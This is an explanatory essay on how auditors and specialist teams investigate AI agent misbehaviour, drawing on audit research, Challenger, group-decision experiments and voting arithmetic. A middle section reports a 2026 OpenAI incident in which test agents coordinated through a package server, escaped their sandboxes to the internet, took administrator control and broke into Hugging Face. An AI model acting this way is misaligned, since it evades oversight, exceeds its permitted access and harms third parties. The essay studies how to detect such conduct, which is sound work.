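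The auditor can test the engineer's inputs without knowing anything about machine learning. The access log contains one change to a limit and 40 payments, so the transcript should contain 41 matching requests. If the transcript shows a request to record a reserve where the log shows the change to the limit, the scaffolding is at fault, not the agent. The auditor can also check that the engineer received every repair estimate the agent opened, including any white text.

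The auditor needs to question the engineer's assumptions more closely. If the engineer blames the model because its written reasoning mentions finishing the job faster, the engineer is assuming that this reasoning accurately records what caused the action. The auditor can ask what else supports the conclusion. An engineer who has also rerun the agent without the old case note has better evidence than one who has only read the transcript.

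The engineer's report should separate facts from judgements. Somebody else can check the statement "I found no instruction to raise the limit in the 52 documents the agent opened". "The model did this of its own accord" is an inference from that statement and could be wrong if a document is missing. If the auditor copies only the inference into the report to the board, a later reader won't know which document to look for.

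Under this procedure, the auditor can check the engineer's records, number of reruns and arithmetic, but cannot independently judge whether a model of this kind would plausibly raise a limit unprompted. The auditor can ask another engineer, but the two engineers may disagree.

### One team or two

The procedure also depends on the auditor listening to the engineer. Researchers have studied the relationship between auditors and specialists mainly in financial audits. In *One Team or Two?*, Bauer, Estep and Malsch (2019) widened the usual idea of the audit team to include specialists, and examined the quality of the relationship between auditors and IT specialists and its implications for team identity and the audit process.

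Estep (2021), in *Auditor Integration of IT Specialist Input on Internal Control Issues*, studied how auditors use an IT specialist's opinion when they classify problems in a company's controls over financial reporting. Auditors with a weaker sense of being on one team with the specialists gave the specialists' input more weight on IT-related problems. The sense of being one team, which managers might want to encourage, can therefore have a disadvantage.

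One possible explanation is that people expect a specialist they see as an outsider to know different things from them. On a close team, they may see the same specialist as one more colleague with an opinion. If something similar happens with AI agents, the insurer's auditor should ask the engineer for a separate, signed report before they discuss a joint draft. Otherwise the team might drop the engineer's doubts while agreeing on the wording.

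Estep measured how much weight auditors gave to advice, but giving it more weight helps only when the advice is good. An auditor who feels like an outsider might also defer to an engineer too easily, which is a reason to keep the checks on inputs and assumptions even when the engineer seems impressive.

Hux, Andiola and Noga (2025) interviewed 33 highly experienced audit and tax professionals for *Auditors’ and Tax Specialists’ Interprofessional Collaboration During Audit Engagements* and found that tax specialists' roles varied between audits. Since roles vary even in an established field such as tax, an auditor can't assume that an engineer will know what "review the transcript" includes.

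Auditors can also have friction with the people they review. ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems. In interviews reported in its *Internal Audit Contribution to the Effectiveness of Information Security*, security staff said that the auditors' approach profoundly affected the relationship. Some saw auditors as "the police", out to catch mistakes, and others saw them as advisors. The relationship also depended on how security staff viewed the auditors' expertise, and a follow-up survey supported this.

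These results are about working relationships, not whether the auditors were right. They still matter because an investigation of an agent relies on people volunteering awkward facts. The engineer has to admit leaving a permission open, and the claims manager has to mention an exception that nobody wrote down. Neither is likely to do so if the auditor seems hostile or doesn't seem to understand the answer.

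### Internal audit at AI developers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes internal audit for the companies that build the most capable models. Schuett argues that an audit team could find weaknesses in a developer's risk management, receive reports from whistleblowers, and give the board a more accurate picture of the risks. Boards otherwise learn much of what they know from the managers responsible for the work.

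Schuett acknowledges that an audit team would slow the company down and that senior managers could capture it. Its value would also depend on whether individual auditors could recognise bad practices. A better reporting line seems least likely to solve this last problem. An auditor who reports to the board but can't understand a model evaluation may simply pass on the developers' view as an independent finding.

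A developer could recruit auditors from its own research staff. They would understand the work, but they might have helped build the systems under review and might hope to return to their old team. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) permits such rotations but warns about their effect on objectivity. It also warns against basing auditors' pay on surveys of the managers they audit or on the number of problems they find. Outside specialists would avoid some of these conflicts but would have to learn an unfamiliar system.

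Timing is another difficulty. The IIA requires an organisation-wide risk assessment at least once a year, and suggests updating the audit plan as often as monthly if conditions change quickly. A developer may change a model, its tools and its instructions within a month. Internal audit could still check whether the company investigates incidents properly, but it would be a poor substitute for people who watch agents every day.

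Most audit teams are probably not ready to judge an AI agent's behaviour. The IIA's suggested skills for auditors include information technology, data analysis and fraud, but not AI specifically. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (IIA, August 2026) describes how auditors could use AI to monitor controls and assess their own evidence. An auditor could learn to do both without learning how to tell why an agent raised a payment limit.

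The same article reports a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to auditors. Only 9% said their organisation had mature integrated assurance, in which audit, risk and compliance staff coordinate their work. Sixty per cent of organisations had not started or were at an early stage. The survey didn't measure knowledge of AI, but it suggests that many auditors would struggle to use an existing arrangement with another team to get that knowledge.

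### Choosing between two engineers

Suppose the insurer's auditor does ask a second engineer. The first thinks an old case note led the agent to raise the limit, while the second thinks the agent would have raised it anyway. Both are qualified, and neither has a conflict of interest. The auditor has to choose between them without the knowledge needed to tell who is right.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, formal credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. None is foolproof. A fluent speaker may win an argument while being wrong, and the agreement of other experts adds little if they all just adopted the same person's view.

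When auditors ask about an expert's qualifications, reputation and financial ties, they are collecting evidence about credentials and bias. The IAASB also tells them to consider their own experience of the expert's previous work, which is a kind of track record. But auditors mostly use this evidence to exclude people who are unqualified or have a serious conflict of interest. It doesn't help much when two suitable experts disagree.

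ISA 620 requires auditors to understand an expert's field well enough to evaluate the expert's work, which assumes they can tell when they understand enough. A novice may not be able to. An auditor checking a property valuation can at least learn a simple formula and look up recent sales. When the auditor is reviewing an AI agent's transcript, the important question may be whether a phrase in the agent's reasoning means anything. Even specialists often disagree about where a run went wrong, as In and colleagues found.

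An engineer's track record is hard to establish because nobody may ever confirm what caused a failure. The auditor could give each engineer a few old transcripts of failures whose causes are known and see who identifies the causes. But Xu and Gao showed that errors researchers plant in transcripts can be unusually easy to spot, so a good score might not carry over to real cases.

Goldman noticed that a novice can sometimes check an expert's claim later, even if the claim was beyond their understanding at first. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look at the sky on the predicted day and see whether the astronomer was right. The auditor can try to turn the engineers' disagreement into a prediction that can be checked in the same way.

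Before anyone runs another test, each engineer writes down how often the agent should raise the limit if it repeats the task 20 times without the case note. The first engineer, who blames the note, expects about two runs. The second expects about 16. The auditor can then compare the predictions with the actual count without understanding how the model works. If the agent raises the limit in 15 runs, the second engineer's explanation is much better. If it does so in nine, neither prediction was close, and both engineers need to explain why.

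The auditor still has to trust somebody to set up the test correctly. But the two engineers can agree on the setup before they know the result, and each has a reason to object to a test that favours the other. This is a stronger safeguard than asking each engineer how confident they are.

Sometimes the test will be impossible because the developer has withdrawn that version of the model or nobody kept a copy of the payment system. The auditor may be left with two competent, honest opinions and no good way to choose between them. The IIA allows auditors to record differing professional views in the audit file. The auditor should give both opinions to the board and explain what evidence would have settled the question and why the insurer no longer has it.

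## What happened when no team saw the whole: OpenAI in 2026

The insurer's auditor knows there is something to investigate and can question everyone who saw part of it. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been in that position in the early summer of 2026. Over about six weeks, different groups of staff each noticed something odd about the company's agents, but they connected these observations only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

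Most of the evidence about their decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. It is the company's account of its own mistakes, and OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had responded. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, a period that came after most of the early decisions.

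### What the agents did and what staff saw

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and had no direct access to the internet, but they could download software packages from an internal server.

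OpenAI intended agents in separate runs to work alone. During training in May, some of them began leaving notes for each other on the package server, and the server became what OpenAI calls a message board. The table compares what the agents were doing, which OpenAI worked out later, with what its staff noticed at the time.

| Date | What agents were doing | What staff saw and did |
|---|---|---|
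| Late May | Exchanging notes and reaching the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Taking administrator control of the package server | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| July 4–6 | Using the server so heavily that it failed | Responders discovered the compromise and rebuilt the server |
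| July 7–8 | Reaching the internet again and starting a new message board | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Breaking into Hugging Face | OpenAI describes no alert |
| July 19–20 | Taking control of some of OpenAI's research systems | Responders investigated a new alert, stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Missing a sign and failing to act on it are different mistakes. The team in May did notice the message board, and the responders in July did act on what they found.

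### Late May: an odd note

The internal team had evidence that agents were breaching a control by using the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed them to do. OpenAI doesn't identify the team, so it is unclear whether its members knew more about security or about models. The company also doesn't explain how they interpreted the behaviour, whom they told, or whether they had a procedure for reporting it.

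The notes may have looked harmless. An agent wrote the first one on May 12, when its task required a file it couldn't reach: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" A researcher could reasonably have blamed a badly designed task and corrected it. A security specialist would probably have worried more about the internet access, since it meant the sandbox wasn't containing the agents. Someone who studies how models behave might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone had started looking for other agents to help them.

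### June 27: a hacking test that looked like hacking

The June alert was for a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services that will accept a connection. Intruders often do this to find their next target. The responders had enough security knowledge to trace the sweep to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. The staff may have regarded the alert as a benign trigger, meaning correct but harmless, since agents in a hacking test will do things that look like hacking. But an agent's task in ExploitGym is to attack an assigned target, not the network around it. The people who ran the evaluation could have said whether the task included a sweep of the research network, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone asked them.

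The responders also needed to know how far the agents had got. On the evening of June 26, agents had created two accounts with administrator powers on the package server. The next day, the server's list of administrators would presumably have shown two names that no employee had added, but it is unclear whether anyone looked at it.

OpenAI's description of the investigation leaves unclear how much the responders understood on June 27. It says they linked the activity to an evaluation that was using the server as "an improvised message board and a network pivot", meaning a machine from which an intruder reaches others. If they understood this at the time, they knew more than the leaders of the response did eight days later, and the knowledge was lost in between. But the description may include things OpenAI learned afterwards, in which case the responders may have seen only a noisy test. OpenAI's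 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, doesn't mention the June alert.

### July 5 to 7: the right repair for a different problem

The security response was quick and competent. The package server failed late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user and software that could run commands, and realised somebody had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the company that makes the server's software.

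According to OpenAI, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. The internal team had seen the board more than a month earlier. The notes were probably in the storage that responders had preserved, but somebody would have needed a reason to read them.

Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, but the notes weren't the whole problem. The model mainly responsible for the later breach had been trained while its agents could use the board and reach the internet, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. The model could therefore be expected to look for another way to do the same things. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. They had a new message board about 16 hours later.

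The responders had answered the security question of how the agents got in, but apparently not the machine-learning questions of why agents in separate runs were working together and whether they would do it again. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart, what evidence that person saw, or whether anyone who studies model behaviour took part.

### How two companies found that they were investigating the same thing

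Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. At that point OpenAI seems to have thought of itself only as a possible victim.

On July 19 an alert about unusual use of the package server's credentials led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. They began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. They saw no sign of a connection with Hugging Face until July 20, when they found its credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and that the name of OpenAI's package server had also appeared in it.

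Each company had half the evidence, and they could combine it quickly because checking whether a credential matches gives a yes-or-no answer. Nobody at Hugging Face needed to understand OpenAI's training methods. The observation from late May would have been harder to pass on, because people could see its importance only if they knew why agents should not have been talking to each other.

### Skill, information, authority, pressure and hindsight

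OpenAI had people with the relevant skills. Its responders identified a serious compromise within a day, and it employs many people who understand the advanced models it builds. But those model experts may not have been available when they were needed. OpenAI doesn't say who was on call on June 27, or whether they could easily reach a researcher or the people who ran ExploitGym.

Missing information explains the July decision better than the June one. The leaders didn't know about the message board, so they couldn't consider it when the evaluations restarted. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, although it improved its monitoring methods during the investigation, when it already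 knew what to look for. The people who received the alert would also have had to find it convincing, and the June run continued after staff received an alert on June 27.

It is hard to tell whether everyone knew who could stop the agents. The on-call staff gave advice, which suggests the decision may have been somebody else's, but OpenAI doesn't say whose. Responders were able to take a server offline on July 5 and stop evaluations on July 19. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who decides, which suggests the old rules were inadequate but doesn't show that they caused the June decision.

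Staff may have felt pressure to continue the evaluations. OpenAI uses them to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so a long halt could delay a product. It resumed them two days after finding the compromise. Managers might have done this because they were in a hurry or because they believed the repair had worked. OpenAI mentions no deadline or instruction to keep going, though a company might well leave such things out of its own report. After the breach, it paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold. It was evidently willing to accept delays once it recognised the danger, but staff could still have felt pressure in June.

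All the early signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. OpenAI seems undecided about how harshly to judge its handling of them. It wrote in its technical report that some signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a shorter account published the same day it wrote that they "should have". In the shorter account, it also conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

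OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled that month or how many had proved harmless, and a fair judgement would require both numbers. If hacking tests set off port-sweep alerts every day, letting one more run continue might have been reasonable. The restart in July is harder to excuse as a mistake visible only in hindsight, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a server, and it had time to ask other teams what they had seen.

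Missing information therefore seems the best explanation for the restart. The evidence about June is too limited to choose between missing information, poor judgement and unclear authority. This does not explain why the information failed to reach the right people, a problem researchers have studied in other organisations.

### How NASA's structure hid a danger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle's booster rockets relied on rubber seals called O-rings to hold in hot gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, managers at the company overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA.

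The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the decision and later joined the staff of the board that investigated the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. She explains both accidents in a chapter of a history published by NASA (2006), using two ideas that could also apply to OpenAI.

The first is the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually accept something that their own standards forbid. Under NASA's design, hot gas was not supposed to erode the O-rings. When it did so on the shuttle's second flight, engineers analysed the damage, calculated that the seals could tolerate more, and kept flying. Each decision made the next one easier. When a good flight followed a bad one, engineers could believe they had solved the problem. Some damage happened in such unusual conditions that nobody expected it to recur, and other damage became so common that it looked normal.

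Vaughan's other idea is *structural secrecy*, in which the way an organisation is divided hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA reviewed every launch at four levels, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information and analysis. Once the engineers had concluded that erosion was acceptable, their conclusion went up the hierarchy along with the data. On the evening before the launch, 34 people in three places held a teleconference about the cold, and nobody told NASA's safety staff about it.

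Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy fits OpenAI's decision in July well. One team had seen the message board in May, but the people leading the response to the compromised server did not know the board existed. However, Vaughan could trace what NASA's engineers told their superiors and why it sounded reassuring, whereas OpenAI's report contains no such record. The team may have sent a warning that somebody misread, or it may have sent nothing.

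The normalisation of deviance is a less convincing explanation here. NASA accepted damaged O-rings over more than 20 flights, with an analysis each time. OpenAI's report describes only one explicit decision to let a suspicious run continue, made at most about five weeks after the first sighting of the message board. When responders found the compromised server in July, they treated it as a serious incident.

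A slower kind of normalisation may have happened before May. OpenAI describes cheating on tasks as a long-standing problem that affects every current frontier model, and says that finding shortcuts is sometimes what developers want. Staff who see agents cheat every week might mistake a new and more dangerous kind of cheating for the usual one. That would resemble what happened at NASA, where small faults on every flight made erosion seem less alarming. But this is speculation, because OpenAI doesn't describe how its staff thought about the message board.

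Vaughan also noticed that although NASA normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe, managers on the teleconference asked them to show that it was unsafe. The advice at OpenAI on June 27 that stopping was not required may reflect a similar assumption that a run should continue unless somebody shows a good reason to end it.

### What groups do with facts that only one member knows

Vaughan's account suggests that OpenAI should have brought the teams together, but psychologists have found that this may not be enough. In a *hidden-profile* experiment, researchers divide the facts among the members of a group so that each person's share points to the wrong answer. The group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know.

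Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four American university students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. The other two each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral.

In 18 of the groups, every member read all of this, and 83% of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only a different two of A's eight good points. The descriptions also made at least one rival look better than A. Together, the four students had every fact about every candidate, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

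Discussion did not help much. In one version of the experiment, 25% of the students with partial information preferred A before they talked and 20% did afterwards. Seven groups with divided information chose A, but all of them included at least two people who had preferred A before the discussion.

Stasser and Titus offer two reasons. People tend to mention facts that support the choice they already favour, and a fact that everybody knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know. A fact known to all four then has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

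Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis. As *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports, they found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information.

The meta-analysis also found that groups made better decisions when they pooled more of the facts that only one member knew. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.56 between the amount pooled and the quality of the decision, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was only 0.25 for how much the discussion focused on such facts. Getting the facts out seems to matter more than spending most of the discussion on them. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998)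 found something similar in groups of three, where only the amount of unshared information that members discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Hearing the facts may not change people's minds. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading information about job candidates, then the record of a discussion that contained every relevant fact. Most participants still failed to identify the best candidate, because they judged the new facts in the light of their first preference. Knowing other people's preferences can make this worse. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of participants found the best answer when they did not know their colleagues' preferences, but only 28% did when they had been told them.

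### Would a meeting have helped?

The facts at OpenAI were similarly divided. In May there were odd notes and some forbidden internet access. In June a hacking test scanned the network, and in July a server had a flaw that responders knew how to fix. Each of these had a fairly reassuring explanation, but together they suggested that agents in separate runs were helping each other get past OpenAI's controls, so fixing one flaw might not stop them.

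Sensible people could each reach the wrong conclusion because each has only one clue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one suspicious evaluation in 100 is a threat to outsiders, and that each of the three clues is five times as likely to appear in a dangerous case as in a harmless one. Someone with one clue should put the chance of a threat at about 5%, and might reasonably let the evaluation continue. Someone with all three should put it at about 56% if the clues are independent. Real clues often have a common cause, which would lower the combined figure, but it could still be high enough to justify stopping the evaluation.

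Structural secrecy better explains what went wrong at OpenAI in July than the experiments do. The students in the experiments sat in one room, knew they had to make a decision and had all the facts between them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team from May, the on-call staff from June and the leaders from July ever discussed the agents together before the breach. The team from May may not even have known that anyone was deciding whether to restart an evaluation.

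The experiments are more useful for predicting what might have happened if OpenAI had held a meeting on July 6. Most people there would have known about the failed server, the flaw and the repair, and one person might have remembered a strange note from May. The group could easily have spent an hour on the repair. If somebody had opened by saying that the on-call staff had already cleared ExploitGym in June, the person who remembered the note might have kept quiet. However, experienced engineers handling a real incident might have done better than students choosing between imaginary candidates.

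### OpenAI's own conclusion

OpenAI concluded that agents can misbehave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It wrote that recognising and responding to such behaviour "can require expertise across multiple specialist teams", and named alignment, safety, security and post-training. Alignment researchers study whether models pursue the goals people intend, and post-training staff shape a model's behaviour after its initial training.

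The list doesn't specifically include the people who design and run evaluations, although OpenAI didn't present it as complete. On June 27, those people were probably best able to say whether the task allowed an agent to scan the research network. They had the domain knowledge that a claims manager would have at the insurer. If nobody asked a test's designers what it permitted, four teams of specialists in models and security could still disagree about it.

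OpenAI also plans to centralise its response to incidents. NASA tried something similar after Challenger, when a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. According to NASA's history, the agency created the office but left each space centre with its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and depended on money from the activities it checked. In 2003, engineers worried that a piece of foam had damaged Columbia during launch and asked for satellite images. Managers blocked the requests because the engineers hadn't followed the proper procedure, and Columbia was destroyed on its way back to Earth.

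## How to combine the judgements of people who each know one part

OpenAI concluded that recognising an agent's misbehaviour can take several teams of specialists. A company that brings them together still has to combine their opinions into one finding, and the same specialists can do this well or badly depending on the procedure they follow.

### Four procedures and their results

At the insurer, the claims manager knows most about the task, the security analyst about the control and the machine-learning engineer about the action's origin. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on their own question and 60% of the time, a little better than chance, on the other two, and that their errors are independent. These figures are invented, and 90% may be too high, because specialists often disagree about failed runs.

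To simplify the arithmetic, we now assume a stricter rule than before, under which misbehaviour requires a yes to all three questions.

When an agent has really misbehaved, the correct answer to all three questions is yes. A specialist who decides alone will recognise the misbehaviour only if they answer all three correctly. With a 0.9 chance of being right on their own question and 0.6 on each of the others, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324, or about 32%.

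The three could instead vote on the finding. Each privately answers all the questions, then votes for or against misbehaviour. Each has a 32.4% chance of voting for it, and a finding of misbehaviour needs at least two votes. The chance of getting them is 3 × 0.324² × 0.676 + 0.324³ = 0.247, or 25%. The majority is less likely to be right than one person alone because each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

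They could also vote on each question and derive the finding from the three results. The majority is right about origin if the engineer and at least one colleague are right (0.9 × 0.84), or if the engineer is wrong and both colleagues are right (0.1 × 0.36). These probabilities add up to 0.792. The same holds for the other two questions, so the chance of three correct answers is 0.792³, or about 50%.

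Finally, each specialist could answer only the questions in their own field. If each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time.

A procedure that recognises more misbehaviour might also accuse more innocent agents. Suppose the action was within the task, but the correct answers to the other two questions are yes. Under the strict rule, the agent did not misbehave. If each specialist answers only the question they know best, they wrongly accuse the agent only when the claims manager is wrong and the other two are right, which happens 8.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). If all three vote on each question, they wrongly accuse it 13.0% of the time (0.208 × 0.792²). If they vote only on the finding, they wrongly accuse it 5.9% of the time. This is the chance that at least two vote against the agent, when the manager does so 3.6%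 of the time (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) and each colleague 21.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6).

| Procedure | Chance of recognising real misbehaviour | Chance of a false finding when the action was within the task |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist decides alone | 32% | 4% for the claims manager, 22% for either colleague |
| Three vote on the finding | 25% | 6% |
| Three vote on each question | 50% | 13% |
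| Three divide the questions | 73% | 8% |

If the insurer has no machine-learning engineer, someone else has to answer the question about origin and will be right only 60% of the time. The chance of recognising misbehaviour then falls from 73% to 49% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6), which is still about as good as a full team that votes on every question.

### When colleagues' votes do harm

In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List calls dividing the questions among groups a "distributed premise-based procedure". List says people who concentrate on one question usually answer it better, but each question then gets fewer votes, so individual errors are less likely to cancel out. A small gain in skill is often enough to make up for this. In one of List's examples, 50 people who are each right 60% of the time face two questions. Splitting them into two groups of 25, with one question each, gives more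 reliable results if this focus makes each person right more than about 64% of the time.

In the insurer's much smaller team, the manager's and analyst's votes on origin improve the answer only if the engineer is right less than about 69% of the time. An engineer who is right more often than that should answer the question alone.

A company that wants everybody to have a say could weight the votes. According to a result that List cites, the best weight for someone who is right with probability r is proportional to log(r/(1 − r)). An engineer who is right 90% of the time then gets more than five times the weight of a colleague who is right 60% of the time. Five such colleagues voting together against the engineer would lose, but six would win. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, derive the same kind of weights for a group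 in which some people judge one question and others judge two less accurately. To use the formula, a company has to know how often each person is right, and few companies will have measured that.

### The discursive dilemma

Voting on the finding and voting on each question can give opposite results even when everybody reasons perfectly from their own answers. The three people at the insurer might answer like this:

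| | Beyond the task? | Breached a control? | The agent's own action? | Misbehaved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Security analyst | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can say yes to every question on which a finding of misbehaviour depends, even when nobody thinks the agent misbehaved. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Lawyers had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct broke it. If one of three judges doubts only the contract, another doubts only the breach, and the third accepts both, two of the three will find the defendant not liable, although a majority accepts each point.

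With the figures used here, the two votes would give different results in a quarter of the cases of real misbehaviour (50% minus 25%). In those cases, anyone who has seen the answers can get the result they want by choosing how to count them, so the insurer should choose a procedure before it has a case.

List and Pettit also proved that any procedure will sometimes produce group answers that contradict each other or leave a question undecided if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, gives everybody equal weight and treats every question alike. A group that wants consistent and complete answers therefore has to drop at least one of these three conditions. Dividing the questions drops equal weight. It also treats the questions differently, because the finding follows from the other answers and nobody votes on it.

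This drawback is acceptable when the people really know different things, but it makes the choice of specialists very important, because a manager who can't change the answers may still be able to choose who gives them.

### Being right by accident

A vote on the finding produced the fewest false findings of the three group procedures in the table, which was its one advantage. In that example it clears the innocent agent 94% of the time. But a majority gets all three answers right only 25% of the time, so the group usually clears the agent without agreeing on the correct reason. It might clear the agent because two people wrongly think an attacker was responsible, and the insurer would then waste a week looking for one.

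*Democracy and Argument*, a short version of Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), studies this difference. In its main example, a university should give a lecturer a permanent post only if the lecturer is good at both teaching and research. Colleagues can vote on teaching and research separately, or only on the post. In the example, everybody is equally competent, and the two qualities are equally likely and independent of each other.

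Voting separately on each quality is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons. If a majority of voters is right about both qualities, both separate votes will be correct, but they can also be correct when the two majorities consist of different people. With three voters who are each right about each quality 60% of the time, both separate votes are correct 42% of the time, while a majority of voters is right about both qualities only 30% of the time.

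If any correct result will do, a single vote on the post can be better than separate votes on teaching and research. According to Bovens and Rabinowicz, this tends to happen when there are few voters, they are not very competent and good candidates are rare. Suppose those three voters judge candidates who each have a one-in-five chance of being good at teaching and the same chance of being good at research. A single vote is right 88% of the time, compared with 82% for separate votes. This is weak support for a single vote, however, because a university that rejected everybody would be right 96% of the time.

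Later papers mostly favour separate votes. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) found that separate votes track the truth better than any other procedure that meets some reasonable conditions, though they are not always easy to use. de Clippel and Eliaz (2015), in *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation*, found them more efficient than a single vote for any finite group of rational people who share the same goal. The voters in Bovens and Rabinowicz's model simply report what they think, which may explain why a single vote sometimes does better there.

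The choice of procedure also depends on which mistakes matter most to the company. In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2018) compared the procedures for two questions and equally competent voters. Voting on each question was best when false positives and false negatives mattered equally. Otherwise, the best procedure depended on how much each kind of error mattered and on the voters' competence.

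Suppose the insurer's team sees as many innocent agents of the kind in the table as guilty ones. A vote on the finding is then better than a vote on each question if a false finding is at least 3.5 times as bad as a missed one. It is better than dividing the questions only if a false finding is about 22 times as bad. Few companies would consider a false finding that much worse, since it usually leads to some investigation and a suspended agent, while a missed one leaves the agent free to do the same thing again.

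### When everybody relies on the same record

People who read the same transcript are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose 8% of transcripts would mislead any engineer about origin, perhaps because the document with the attacker's instruction is missing. An engineer who is right 90% of the time overall is then right about 98% of the time on the other transcripts. If errors were independent, a majority of three such engineers would be right 97% of the time. Because they share a transcript, the majority is right only 92% of the time, and a hundred engineers would do no better.

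Dietrich and List (2004) proved, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, that as such a jury grows, its chance of reaching the correct verdict approaches the chance that the shared evidence isn't misleading. A team that doubts its answer about origin may therefore gain more from a different record, such as a server log the agent couldn't edit, than from another reader of the same transcript.

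Shared errors on different questions do less damage. If the three specialists were always right or wrong together, they would recognise misbehaviour 90% of the time instead of 73%. The team does much worse if one specialist persuades the others to adopt answers outside that specialist's expertise. If the first speaker's answers to all three questions prevailed in one case out of five, the team would recognise misbehaviour only 65% of the time. If they prevailed in every case, the team would be no better than one specialist deciding alone.

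### If the agent only has to exceed its task or breach a control

The strict rule would wrongly clear an agent that used a colleague's password to pay the right supplier. The original rule requires that the action was the agent's own and that the answer to at least one of the other two questions is yes. The next table shows how often each procedure leads to a finding of misbehaviour, using the same 90% and 60% figures.

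| What really happened | Vote on the finding | Vote on each question | Divide the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour: the agent exceeded its task and breached a control | 70% | 76% | 89% |
| Misbehaviour: the agent only exceeded its task | 57% | 66% | 82% |
| No misbehaviour: an attacker caused the same excess and breach | 19% | 20% | 10% |
| No misbehaviour: the agent did nothing wrong | 31% | 30% | 17% |

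Dividing the questions is now best in every row. For example, the specialists find misbehaviour in the first case if the engineer and at least one of the other two are right (0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891). But they also accuse about one in six innocent agents, because a mistaken yes to either of two questions can now be enough. They should therefore see only cases that already look suspicious.

The discursive dilemma can also produce the opposite result under this rule. Suppose everybody agrees that the action was the agent's own. The manager thinks it exceeded the task but breached no control, the analyst thinks it breached a control but stayed within the task, and the engineer sees nothing wrong. Two of the three find misbehaviour, but a majority rejects each of their reasons.

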